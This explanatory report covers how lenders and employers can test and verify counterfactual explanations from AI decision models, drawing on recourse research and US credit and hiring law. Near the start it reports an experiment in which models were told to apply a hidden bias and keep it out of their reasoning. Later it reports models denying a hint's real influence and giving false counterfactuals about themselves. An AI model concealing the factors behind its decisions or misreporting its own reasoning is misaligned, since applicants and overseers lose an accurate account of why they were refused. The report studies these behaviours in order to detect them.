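If the postcode made no systematic difference, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 15.1 is strong evidence that it does. The lender should reconsider any refused applicants from postcode B whom the model would have approved with postcode A.

The result of a name swap can still be hard to interpret, because names that signal race also suggest social class and vary in how familiar they are. *AgentFairBench* (2026) notes that no test based on names can fully separate these effects. Changing only the name can also miss racial bias if the address and college still point to the applicant's race, so the lender may need to change several details together.

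The lender also has to think of the right details to change. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read a sample of applications and suggest what might matter. This is how they found the effect of a formal tone. To test the method, they instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. The method detected 85% of these planted biases, so a lender that finds nothing may still have missed one.

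## Checking the counterfactual before it is sent

A lender can also use fresh re-runs to catch false counterfactuals, because it controls the model that refused the application and can test the model's suggestion before sending a letter. This is the best argument for using self-generated counterfactuals, since Mayne and colleagues measured error rates for unchecked statements. If the lender checks, a wrong suggestion uses some computing time, but the applicant will probably never see it.

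### From a suggestion to a tested figure

The lender could work through these steps:

1. Keep the model version, prompt and settings exactly as they were when the model refused the application.
2. Run the original application again several times. If the model sometimes approves it, the refusal was partly chance, and the lender should reconsider the application before explaining anything.
3. Ask the model for a change that would have led to approval.
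4. Run the altered application several times, each in a new session, and discard the suggestion if the model still refuses.
5. Shrink the change until it only just reverses the decision.
6. Confirm the final figure with a larger number of new runs.
7. Store the model version, the prompt, every altered application and every output, including the failures.

In step 3, the lender should ask for any change that would alter the decision, not the smallest one, because Mayne and colleagues got far more valid answers that way and step 5 will shrink the change anyway. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes a search tool, CFNOW, that works in the same order. It finds a change that alters the classification, then refines it.

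The figures in the altered application also have to be consistent with each other. The applicant in the example owes $8,200 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000. If the lender changes utilisation to 45% but leaves the balance at $8,200, the application contradicts itself, and the model's output is weak evidence of what it would produce for a real person who owes $4,500.

### How many re-runs are enough

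A single approval could be luck, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that even with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero, repeats of the same prompt gave different outputs about a quarter of the time for GPT-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. Different wording doesn't always mean a different decision, but it may when a case is close to the decision boundary.

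If the model approves an altered application with probability p on each run, the chance of n approvals in a row is pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and n = 59:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

So if the true approval rate were below 95%, the lender would get 59 approvals out of 59 less than 5% of the time. After such a result it can say with 95% confidence that the approval rate is at least 95%. Shorter tests support much weaker claims:

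| Runs, all approved | Approval rate is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The lender has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it plans 93 runs, it can allow one refusal and still claim an approval rate of at least 95%. But it can't keep repeating the 59-run test until the change passes. A change that leads to approval 94% of the time has a 2.6% chance of passing one test, but about a 23% chance of passing at least one of ten.

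### Finding the 45% threshold

Suppose the lender asks for a change in utilisation alone, and the model suggests 30%. Five re-runs confirm that it approves at 30%, and five more that it refuses at 82%. The lender can now use bisection, which means testing the middle of the range and keeping the half in which the decision switches. It runs each value five times and goes by the majority, rounding to whole percentages:

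| Refused at | Approved at | Value tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 30% | 56% | refused |
| 56% | 30% | 43% | approved |
| 56% | 43% | 49% | refused |
| 49% | 43% | 46% | refused |
| 46% | 43% | 44% | approved |
| 46% | 44% | 45% | approved |

The model approves at 45% and refuses at 46%, so the threshold is 45%. The lender uses one call to get the suggestion, ten to check the two ends of the range, 30 for the bisection and 59 to confirm the 45% figure, for a total of 100. Testing every whole percentage from 81 down to 45 instead of bisecting would take 185 calls rather than 30.

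At 2.75 cents per call, the procedure's hundred calls would cost about $2.75. This estimate assumes an application of 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) and a 100-token decision. It uses the Claude Opus 4.6 prices that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which are $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A model that writes out long reasoning before each decision would cost more.

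### What the arithmetic assumes

The 59-run calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which may not be true if the lender sends them all at once. Providers process requests in batches, and *LLM Output Drift* (2025) cites work by Thinking Machines Lab that identified varying batch sizes as the main reason identical prompts get different answers. All 59 runs may give the same result on a quiet server at night, but that result may differ from what the model would have decided on a busy afternoon. Spreading the runs over several days and times would help. If the system is fully deterministic, one run is enough to show what the model does with that exact application.

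Bisection assumes that the decision switches only once between 82% and 30%. Suppose the model also approves between 62% and 65%. The lender would miss this range because the search goes straight from 82% to 56%. "Had your utilisation been 45%, we would have approved" would still be true, but a drop to 45% would not be the smallest change that works. Testing 75%, 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 50% as well would take 30 more runs and catch this example, though it could miss a narrower range.

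A model can also refuse applicants whose utilisation is below 45%. For example, it might refuse someone at 0% because the file shows no recent borrowing. The lender should therefore write "45%" in the letter, not "45% or less", unless it has tested lower figures too.

### Letting an algorithm find the change

A lender can also use an algorithm to find the counterfactual and have the language model only put it into words. A well-known algorithm for this is DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which is designed to give each person several different options (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, 2019).

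DiCE looks for k altered applications, c₁ to cₖ, that together make this total as small as possible:

(1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

Here f is the model, x the original application and y the decision the applicant wants. The total has three parts:

- The yloss term penalises altered applications that the model wouldn't approve. If the model's raw score is s, with approval above 0, the penalty is 1 − s, or zero once s reaches 1. An application that scores −0.5 gets a penalty of 1.5, while one that scores 2 gets none. Because the penalty stops at 1, the search has no incentive to turn the applicant into an ideal borrower.
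- The dist term penalises large changes. For numerical features it uses the formula from Wachter and colleagues, which divides each change by how much that feature usually varies.
- The det(K) term rewards variety. With two altered applications at a distance d from each other, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)². That is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much closeness and variety count. Mothilal and colleagues used 0.5 and 1. The search then runs as follows:

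1. Put every feature on a scale from 0 to 1, and turn categories such as "rents" or "owns" into separate columns.
2. Start from k random applications.
3. Calculate how the total would change if each feature moved slightly, and move all of them a little in the direction that lowers it. Repeat this up to 5,000 times, or until the total settles and the model approves the results.
4. Return small numerical changes to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the model still approves.

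Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, on 500 people from each of four datasets, two of them about loans. Nearly all of its counterfactuals for a small neural network were valid, meaning they changed the model's decision, even when the researchers asked for ten per person. DiCE consults the model throughout its search, so it doesn't have to guess where the decision boundary lies.

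This method suits a conventional scoring model better than a language model. Step 3 needs access to the model's internal calculations, and a lender that rents a language model usually gets only text. DiCE also needs a fixed list of features, which bank statements don't provide. With a language model, the lender would have to pick a few features itself and test them using only the model's outputs, as in the bisection.

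### Errors in the wording

Even if the algorithm finds a true counterfactual, the language model can describe it wrongly. Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, measured how often this happens. They used DiCE to find counterfactuals for a decision tree, then asked language models to explain them and to list each changed feature with its old and new values. A model with 32 billion parameters got the whole list right for 86.5% of cases in a dataset about income, but only 59% in one about Titanic survival. Much smaller models did better after training on this task. In the best set-ups, one model merged three drafts by another, and the whole list was right for 99.5% of the income cases and 79% of the Titanic cases. In one example, a draft wrongly attributed the outcome to the person's age, which hadn't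 changed, and the merging model caught the mistake.

These figures come from checking the lists, not the prose, so the prose may contain other errors. The models were also fairly small. A newer test by Van den Bulck and colleagues includes stronger models, but they were putting SHAP values into words, not counterfactuals. On the German Credit data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly stated whether a factor had helped or hurt the applicant 98% of the time, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4.1 and 60.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Across all four datasets, most of these errors presented a factor that had helped as a reason for the refusal. For example, having no checking account sounds like a weakness, and GPT-4o-mini always described it as one, although it counted in applicants' favour in this scoring model.

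A lender can check the wording automatically too. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tests a system in which a language model extracts the factual claims from each narrative, a simple program compares them with the original figures, and the same language model rewrites the text to fix any mismatches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this cut the number of narratives with errors from 30 out of 100 to 3. But the models sometimes misread correct narratives when extracting the claims. The automatic grader in an earlier system, *Explingo* (2024), had similar trouble with comparative words such as "larger".

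None of this is necessary for a single tested figure, because the lender can have ordinary software fill in the blanks in a fixed sentence from the test record: "If your [factor] had been [value] and everything else had been the same, we would have approved this application."

### Training models to explain themselves truthfully

If models could learn to predict their own decisions, the lender would need fewer tests. Two recent studies tried to teach models to do this, with mixed results.

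Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, had to construct the training examples themselves, because nobody has a supply of explanations known to be true. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell:

influence of a word = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without the word)

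For questions about which word had mattered most, the researchers used the word with the largest influence as the target answer. For counterfactuals, they replaced that word with one that fit the model's second most likely answer. If the model had called "I hate waking up early" negative, the counterfactual would be "I love waking up early". They then trained two versions of Tulu 2, an older open model, on 50,000 such examples at a time, and tested the new explanations with fresh re-runs.

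The table shows how often the models' one-word counterfactuals were valid:

| Task | 7B model, before | After | 13B model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tweet positive or negative? | 17% | 24% | 30% | 60% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 8% | 17% | 24% | 19% |
| What is a news item about? | 9% | 25% | 5% | 42% |

Training helped in five of the six cases, but even in the best result, 40% of the counterfactuals were invalid. The one-word limit makes the task hard, since some answers depend on several words. The training examples were also imperfect. Only 43.5% of the tweet counterfactuals constructed for the 13B model were valid.

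Training on one type of explanation also helped with another. A model trained only to name the most important word in a tweet got better at writing counterfactuals for tweets. But models trained to write counterfactuals for one task struggled to produce valid ones for another. If the same is true of lending, training a model to explain car loan decisions might not improve its explanations of mortgage decisions.

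Karvonen and colleagues started from experiments on real behaviour. In their system, CHIVE, Claude Opus 4.6 looks for odd responses by another model, edits the prompt to find the cause, and samples new responses after each edit. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When Claude renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

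They turned thousands of these experiments into yes-or-no questions and trained two models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. They then tested the models on something the training hadn't covered, which was whether removing a hint from the prompt would change the answer. The hint had really changed the answer in half of the cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The accuracy figures here follow from the error rates they report:

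| Model | Type of hint | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Influential hints missed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | cue in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | cue in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 55% |

The larger model could tell the cases apart better than its accuracy suggests, but it nearly always answered that the hint had made no difference. This error would particularly worry a lender, because the model would be denying a real influence.

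Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which is closer to what a letter must contain, but this worked less well. The larger model got better at recognising when a hint had caused its answer, from 59% to 68%, but the smaller one didn't improve. When other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

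In a further test, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Earlier studies disagree about whether models have any special knowledge of themselves, but this result gives a lender little reason to ask the deciding model, rather than another model, for a counterfactual.

### What a passed test proves

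Karvonen and colleagues point out that predicting the result of an edit isn't useful in itself, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. The lender can do the same with the counterfactual in its letter. Once 59 re-runs have confirmed the 45% figure, the evidence for it is the re-runs rather than the model's claim, so it doesn't matter whether the figure first came from the deciding model, another model or a loan officer's guess.

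The test shows that the change reverses the decision, but not whether the changed features were the principal reasons for the refusal. The applicant who scored 570 on the scorecard would pass every re-run at 45% utilisation, although their credit history and late payments had lost them four times as many points as utilisation had. The features changed can also depend on the search method. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) compared DiCE with a variant designed to make only changes that people can readily perceive, and the two changed different features for the same model. Re-running the model on either method's counterfactuals wouldn't show which features belong in the notice.

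Re-runs could help the lender look for the principal reasons, but only with a different experiment. The lender could adapt the Wells Fargo procedure by using approval rates in place of scores. It would test every combination in which each factor takes either the applicant's value or an approved profile's value. Four factors have 16 combinations, so running each one 59 times would take 944 runs and cost about $26 at the prices above. Ten factors have 1,024 combinations, which would cost about $1,660 per applicant, although testing a random sample would be cheaper. The result would still depend on which approved profile the lender chose.

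## Whether an applicant who follows the counterfactual will be approved

After 59 fresh re-runs, a lender can truthfully write, "If your utilisation had been 45% and everything else had been the same, we would have approved this application." Many applicants will take that to mean "pay your cards down to 45% and we will approve you", but the re-runs only support a statement about one altered application and one version of the model. Later approval also depends on whether the applicant can make the change, what else in their file changes in the meantime, and which model the lender is using when they reapply.

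*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) illustrates the difference with a homeowner who is refused a loan. Telling him that he would have been approved with $10,000 more income explains the decision, while telling him that the lender could approve the loan if he accepted a 20-year term instead of a 10-year one also tells him what he can do. The lender can make this happen because it controls the terms, but it has much less control over whether a lower card balance will lead to approval next year.

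### Changes the applicant cannot make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned the search for recourse into an optimisation problem. For a refused applicant x, their method looks for the cheapest set of changes, a, that leads to approval:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) contains only the changes this applicant could make. Nobody can lower their age, so the change in age must be zero. People can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of credit cards they hold must be a whole number. Lenders can measure the difficulty of a change in percentiles, so that moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile of income has a difficulty of 0.20.

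For linear models, such as a simple scorecard, the method either finds the easiest change that would get the applicant approved or proves that none exists. With that proof, the lender would know that it had refused someone who could do nothing to get approved. A lender that uses a language model can't get such a proof by re-running the model, because it can test only some of the possible changes to a file full of bank statements.

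A developer's routine choices can leave refused applicants with no way to get approved. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on data from 30,000 credit card customers, varying a standard setting that makes a model use fewer features. The setting hardly affected accuracy, but at high values some refused customers could do nothing to get approved, and for the others the median difficulty of the changes they needed nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39 on their measure. The cause was a feature recording whether the customer had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one for recent defaults, since a default stops being recent with time.

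Gaps in the training data can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Ustun and colleagues trained a model on data that excluded everyone under 35. The typical young adult it refused had to move at least one feature by 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 for a model trained on all ages.

### Accurate reasons that applicants can't use

Lenders often choose the reasons in a notice by taking the features with the largest SHAP values. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often refused applicants could use such a list to get approved. They trained models on three public lending datasets, listed up to four reasons for each refusal, and checked whether changing any one of those features alone could reverse it. These are the results for logistic regression:

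| Dataset | People | No change works | One feature is enough | Several must change | SHAP list has no usable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit lines (HELOC) | 5,842 | 22% | 41% | 37% | 77% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 7% | 74% | 18% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 16% | 72% | 12% | 47% |

The three middle columns divide up the refused applicants. On German Credit, one change would have been enough to get 74% of them approved, yet no SHAP list included a feature that would have been enough on its own. Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, helped only partly, since 70% of the lists on the home equity data still had no usable feature.

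Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score instead. For feature j, this is the share of the applicant's possible changes to that feature that lead to approval:

μⱼ(x) = Pr(f(x + a) = approve | a ∈ Aⱼ(x))

In their example, a refused applicant is 24, has three loans and has no guarantor. The model would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so two of the three possible changes work and the score for loans is 2/3. Adding a guarantor would also get them approved, so the score for the guarantor is 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

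The score treats every possible change as equally likely, including drastic ones, and a list of high-scoring features doesn't tell the applicant how much to change them. In a version of Give Me Some Credit with exact figures, one person with 99% utilisation would have been approved at 66%, rejected at 55%, and approved again only once utilisation fell to about 50%. Another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, could get approved only by earning at least $581 less. A lender should probably fix a model that approves someone only if they earn less before explaining any of its decisions.

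Responsiveness scores can't replace the principal reasons either, because a feature can be responsive without having counted against the applicant. Income didn't count against the applicant who scored 570, for example, but an income of $66,000 would have led to approval. Cheon and colleagues also suggest withholding explanations from people whose refusal no change could reverse, and alerting developers or regulators instead. A US lender can't withhold the reasons, because those applicants have the same right to them as everyone else. It could give the reasons and add that it found no change that would have led to approval.

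### Paying the card from savings

A counterfactual changes one figure and holds the others still, but an applicant who acts on it may not be able to. Take a simple lender that looks only at card utilisation and savings, and approves anyone who scores at least 80:

score = 100 − utilisation (in %) + savings ÷ $200

An applicant has $5,000 in savings and owes $8,200 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000. The lender tells them, correctly, that they would have been approved at 45% utilisation. They use their savings to pay off $3,700 of the debt and reapply.

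| | Utilisation | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 82% | $5,000 | 43 | refused |
| Counterfactual in the letter | 45% | $5,000 | 80 | approved |
| After paying $3,700 from savings | 45% | $1,300 | 61.5 | refused |
| After paying $5,000 from savings | 32% | $0 | 68 | refused |

Each $100 the applicant pays from savings gains one point for utilisation and loses half a point for savings, so they run out of money before their score reaches 80. The advice would have worked if they had paid from their wages, but this wasn't in the letter.

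Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, deal with this by modelling how features affect one another. In their example, a lender approves anyone for whom salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a $75,000 salary and a $25,000 balance falls short by $25,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary:

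balance = 0.3 × salary + other savings

To predict the effect of a raise, the method first calculates this applicant's other savings, which are $25,000 − $22,500 = $2,500. It then changes the salary to $85,000 and recalculates the balance as $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000. The total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, although the counterfactual specified $25,000.

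Karimi and colleagues prove that an applicant who follows a counterfactual is certain to end up with the file it describes only if the features they change don't affect any others. They propose searching instead for the easiest action, and judging each action by the whole file that would result. This requires equations for how one part of a person's finances affects another, which lenders rarely have. A lender may know that customers often pay off cards from savings without knowing whether a particular applicant will.

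### When the lender changes the model

At $300 a month, paying off $3,700 takes just over a year. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, tested whether advice survives that kind of delay. They trained a model, generated advice for everyone it refused, trained a new model of the same type on newer or corrected data, and checked how many people who had followed the advice the new model would still refuse. For German Credit and its later corrected version, the failure rates were:

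| Type of model | Advice limited to actionable changes | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8% | 4% |
| Random forest | 35% | 37% |
| XGBoost | 8% | 24% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% |

Advice based on a causal model also failed 96% of the time with a random forest. With bail records from 1978 and 1980, at least 97% of the advice from logistic regression failed, although both models were about 95% accurate. The datasets are small or old, and the failure rates vary too much to predict what would happen at a particular lender. But they show that a lender can't assume an accurate new model will approve applicants who followed old advice.

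Rawal and colleagues also show that cheaper advice is more likely to fail. Under their assumptions, if the decision boundary moves against applicants by δ, the share of advice that fails is at least:

1 − e^(−ρδ)

Here 1/ρ is the average distance by which the advice clears the old boundary. If that average is 5 percentage points of utilisation and the boundary tightens by 2, about 33% of the advice fails. If the average is 10 points, 18% fails. The 45% figure is especially fragile because the lender deliberately reduced the change until it was barely enough for approval, so even a slightly stricter model would refuse the applicant.

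### Advice that survives an update

A lender can make its advice more likely to work by recommending a bigger change. Suppose it expects its next model's threshold to be anywhere between 35% and 55% utilisation, with every value equally likely. Advice to reach 45% then has a 50% chance of working. Reaching 40% instead of 45% would cost the applicant $500 more and raise the chance to 75%, while reaching 35% instead of 45% would cost $1,000 more and make approval certain.

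Researchers have become good at calculating such margins. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) gives a method for finding the least demanding advice that is guaranteed to still work after a limited change to a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression. *ElliCE* (2026) produces advice that works for every model in an approximate set of equally accurate replacements.

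However, adding this margin means the applicant has to change more. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) tested three such methods on 39 datasets and found that more durable advice tends to push people towards the profile of the typical approved applicant, who usually belongs to the majority group. In most settings, the more durable advice also widened the gap between groups in how much people had to change.

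Ganesh and colleagues want lenders to share the work. When a lender retrains, it can usually produce many models that perform about equally well, and it could choose one that honours its past advice. If each new model has a probability p of approving someone who followed the advice, the chance that at least one of k models will do so is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5, the chance that at least one model will approve an applicant who followed the advice is 87.5% for three models and 99.9% for ten. But this formula covers one applicant, and the lender has to use the same model for everybody. Different models may approve different applicants who followed the advice. When Ganesh and colleagues chose the model that approved the most of these applicants overall, the success rate rose most where it had been moderate. Where nearly all the advice had failed, even choosing from 100 models made little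 difference.

A lender that rents a language model can't train 100 versions of it, but it can keep the altered applications described in its past denial letters and run them through each model or prompt it is considering. It would then know how many past applicants the new model or prompt would reject even if they made the changes in their letters, and could warn them before they spend more money.

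### Training a model to leave a way back

A lender that builds its own model can also try to make sure that recourse exists in the first place. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, did this by changing what the model minimises in training:

ℓ(g(x), y) + λ · min over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(g(x + δ), 1)

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong outcome y. The second penalises the model if an applicant would still get a low score after making the most helpful change δ from a permitted set Δ. The weight λ sets how heavily the second penalty counts relative to the first.

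They then choose the pass mark using a separate sample of people. With the settings they tested, the lender can be 95% confident that at least 95% of people will either be approved outright or have a permitted change that would get them approved. A lender could meet this standard by approving everybody, so the model's accuracy also matters.

The new training raised the share of refused people with recourse from 21% to 50% on an income dataset, and from 80% to 86% on German Credit. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 10 percentage points on all four datasets, so Ross and colleagues' description of the loss as unnoticeable seems generous. Setting the pass mark to meet the 95% guarantee reduced accuracy little further on three of the datasets, but on the income data it reduced F1, a common measure of accuracy, to 0.53, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary model. The guarantee also depends on future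 applicants resembling past ones, and it applies to one fixed model, so it ends when the lender retrains.

### Language models as advisers

An applicant might not need the lender's help if language models gave good advice about decisions. Arunkumar V tested whether they do, using systems with written rules. In one case, a family was refused public housing because it had assets above $100,000 and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. Gemma-4-12B's explanation mentioned only the assets, so if the family brought them below the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again.

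Advanced models usually cited facts that could have reversed a refusal, but an applicant also needs to know what to change them to. For 13 models, most of them small, Arunkumar V applied the advice exactly as written and reran the rules. This led to approval for 8% to 56% of the explanations, depending on the model. Arunkumar V also asked three of the small models what exactly would need to change, which is close to asking for a self-generated counterfactual. More than 80% of their answers proposed a usable change, but only 17% to 21% led to approval.

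Asking for every rule behind the refusal helped more. Across 14 open models, the share of explanations that cited enough facts to reverse the decision rose by 14 to 61 percentage points. Gemma-4-31B's share fell from 97% to 58% when it was given only the application and the decision, without the rules. An applicant's own chatbot would have only that information after a credit refusal.

A compliance team that uses a second model to review letters should also choose its question carefully. When Arunkumar V asked GPT-6 Luna whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, its ratings were only slightly better than chance at identifying explanations that could lead to approval. The ratings were almost perfect at this when the question was whether acting on the explanation would work.

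### What US credit law promises

US credit law requires a lender to give its reasons for a refusal, but not to offer the applicant a way to get approved. A lender that refuses someone because of an old bankruptcy must report that reason accurately, but doesn't have to advise them on what to do next. If an applicant pays down their credit cards and reapplies, the lender may refuse them again, as long as it sends a new notice with accurate reasons and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to keep using the same model or pass mark.

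A lender must disclose a principal reason for refusing an applicant even if the applicant can do nothing about it. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) argues that the rules presuppose that a refused applicant can identify what to change. Congress hoped that applicants could do this, but compliance doesn't require it.

### The case for and against a duty to provide recourse

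Ustun and colleagues argue that recourse should be a policy goal in its own right. They suggest that the law could require lenders to audit a model for recourse before using it, or to give each refused applicant a list of changes that would lead to approval. Their main argument is that people should have some means of influencing decisions that affect their livelihoods. Ganesh and colleagues add that recourse is an implicit contract, and an applicant who spends a year following a lender's advice has kept their side of it.

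Recourse can also be unequal in ways that approval rates don't show. Using mortgage data, Fang and colleagues found that refused women had to make larger changes than refused men to get approved, even when the model passed standard fairness tests. Penalising this gap in training cut the gap by more than half, with modest effects on predictions. A version that accounted for causal effects cut it by over 90% but increased the lender's expected losses. Fang and colleagues suggest that such a gap could be challenged under Regulation B's effects test, but the CFPB removed that test in April 2026.

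A serious objection is that recourse can harm the borrower. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that advice may turn a refusal into an approval without making the person more likely to repay. The applicant then gets a loan they can't afford. Lenders could recommend only changes that also improve repayment, but they would need evidence that those changes cause the improvement, and most lenders don't have it.

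Applicants may also game the explanations, and language models probably make this problem worse. Gemma 3 27B approved more applications when they were written in a formal tone. If a lender had to disclose that, applicants could have a chatbot rewrite their covering letters, and tone would no longer give the model whatever information it had before. But this is a better argument for removing tone from the decision than for keeping its effect secret. Disclosing that lower card debt helps is much less risky, because applicants can't easily fake lower debt, and US credit bureaus already offer simulators that show people how to raise their scores.

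Lenders also have good reasons to change their policies. If unemployment rises or a model turns out to underestimate defaults, a lender that had to honour last year's advice would make loans it now expects to lose money on. Guaranteed recourse would also discourage lenders from using facts that applicants can't change, such as a past default, even when these predict repayment well.

These objections are strong against a duty to approve everyone who follows the advice, but much weaker against a duty to tell applicants how far they can rely on it. A lender could date the counterfactual, explain that it assumes nothing else in the file changes, and state that it doesn't promise approval. This would cost the lender almost nothing and might stop an applicant from emptying their savings account to follow the advice.

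As a compromise, the lender could promise to honour the 45% figure for 90 days, provided the rest of the file was no worse, and keep the old model available for that period. But few applicants could find $3,700 that quickly without using savings or borrowing elsewhere. A one-year promise would help far more of them but would also expose the lender to a year of changes in the economy.

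## What US law requires in hiring and insurance

The duty to give reasons is often weaker outside credit decisions. Many employers have no such duty, and an insurer's duty depends on the state. An employer or insurer that sends a model's own counterfactual explanation may therefore be volunteering a statement the law didn't require, and taking on the risk that it is false.

Suppose an employer in Denver uses a language model to screen applicants for a warehouse supervisor job. The model recommends against interviewing an applicant who has managed staff for two years. When the employer asks what would have changed the recommendation, the model generates "had you had three years' experience, I would have recommended an interview". In fresh runs, the model still recommends against an interview at three years and recommends one only at five. The untested explanation is therefore false, and a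 tested one would give five years.

### Background checks

The main federal notice duty in hiring comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act and applies only if the employer relies on a consumer report, such as a background check from a screening company. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy of it and a written description of their rights (15 U.S.C. 1681b(b)(3)). After rejecting them, the employer must send a notice that names the screening company and explains how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

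Neither notice has to say why the employer rejected the applicant. Section 1681m requires the second notice to state that the screening company is "unable to provide the consumer the specific reasons why the adverse action was taken", but the Act doesn't require the employer to provide those reasons instead.

The notices are meant to help people catch mistakes. If a report attributes a stranger's conviction to the applicant, they can see the error in their copy of the report. A counterfactual can't replace that copy, even if the employer has tested it. An untested one could make the mistake harder to find. If the counterfactual wrongly gives length of experience as the reason, the applicant may check their employment dates and overlook the conviction.

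The Denver applicant wouldn't get either notice, because the employer used only the CV they sent.

### Are AI applicant scores consumer reports?

That could change if the employer buys its scores from a vendor. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which sells software that scores applicants for employers. They argue that the scores are consumer reports and that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau.

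The Act defines both terms broadly. A consumer report can be any information about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a consumer reporting agency supplies for use in a hiring decision. A company can be such an agency if, for a fee, it regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others.

The applicants' argument is strongest against a vendor that gathers data from outside the application and sells employers its own assessment, and weaker against one whose software employers run on the CVs they receive. Eightfold responded that its platform uses data that candidates chose to share or its customers provided. The CFPB took a position close to the applicants' in a 2024 circular on hiring scores, but withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with its circulars on credit denials.

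If the applicants are right, employers would have to show people the vendor's report before rejecting them because of it, but still wouldn't have to give them reasons. The vendor would have to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" under section 1681e(b). If its report included the model's sentence about three years' experience, that duty would arguably cover the sentence, and a fresh re-run is an obvious way to catch the error.

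### New York City and Illinois

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which "job qualifications and characteristics" it will assess. If the Denver employer gave a similar notice, it would include a line such as "experience of managing staff", in the same words for every candidate.

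Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, requires employers to disclose their use of AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It also bans uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect and the use of zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. An employer could therefore break the law by using a model that applies a stricter standard to people from one neighbourhood, whatever reasons the employer gave for its decisions.

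Neither law requires an employer to explain a particular rejection, so an employer doesn't have to provide a counterfactual, and providing one doesn't replace the notices. A counterfactual could still matter if the applicant sues for discrimination. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination partly from the falsity of an employer's explanation. A model's mistake is not the same as an employer's lie, but an employer that sends an incorrect counterfactual has put a false explanation in writing.

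### Insurance

Insurers must also send a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act if they refuse cover or charge more because of a consumer report. As in hiring, the notice doesn't have to give the insurer's own reasons. The duty to disclose a credit score and its key factors may not apply to scores that predict insurance claims, because the Act defines a credit score as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as default.

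However, an insurer may need a counterfactual to decide whether it has to send the notice at all. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a higher premium triggers the notice only if the customer would have paid less had the insurer not taken their credit report into account. An insurer can check this by recalculating the premium with neutral credit information:

| Customer | Premium charged | Premium with neutral credit information | Notice required? |
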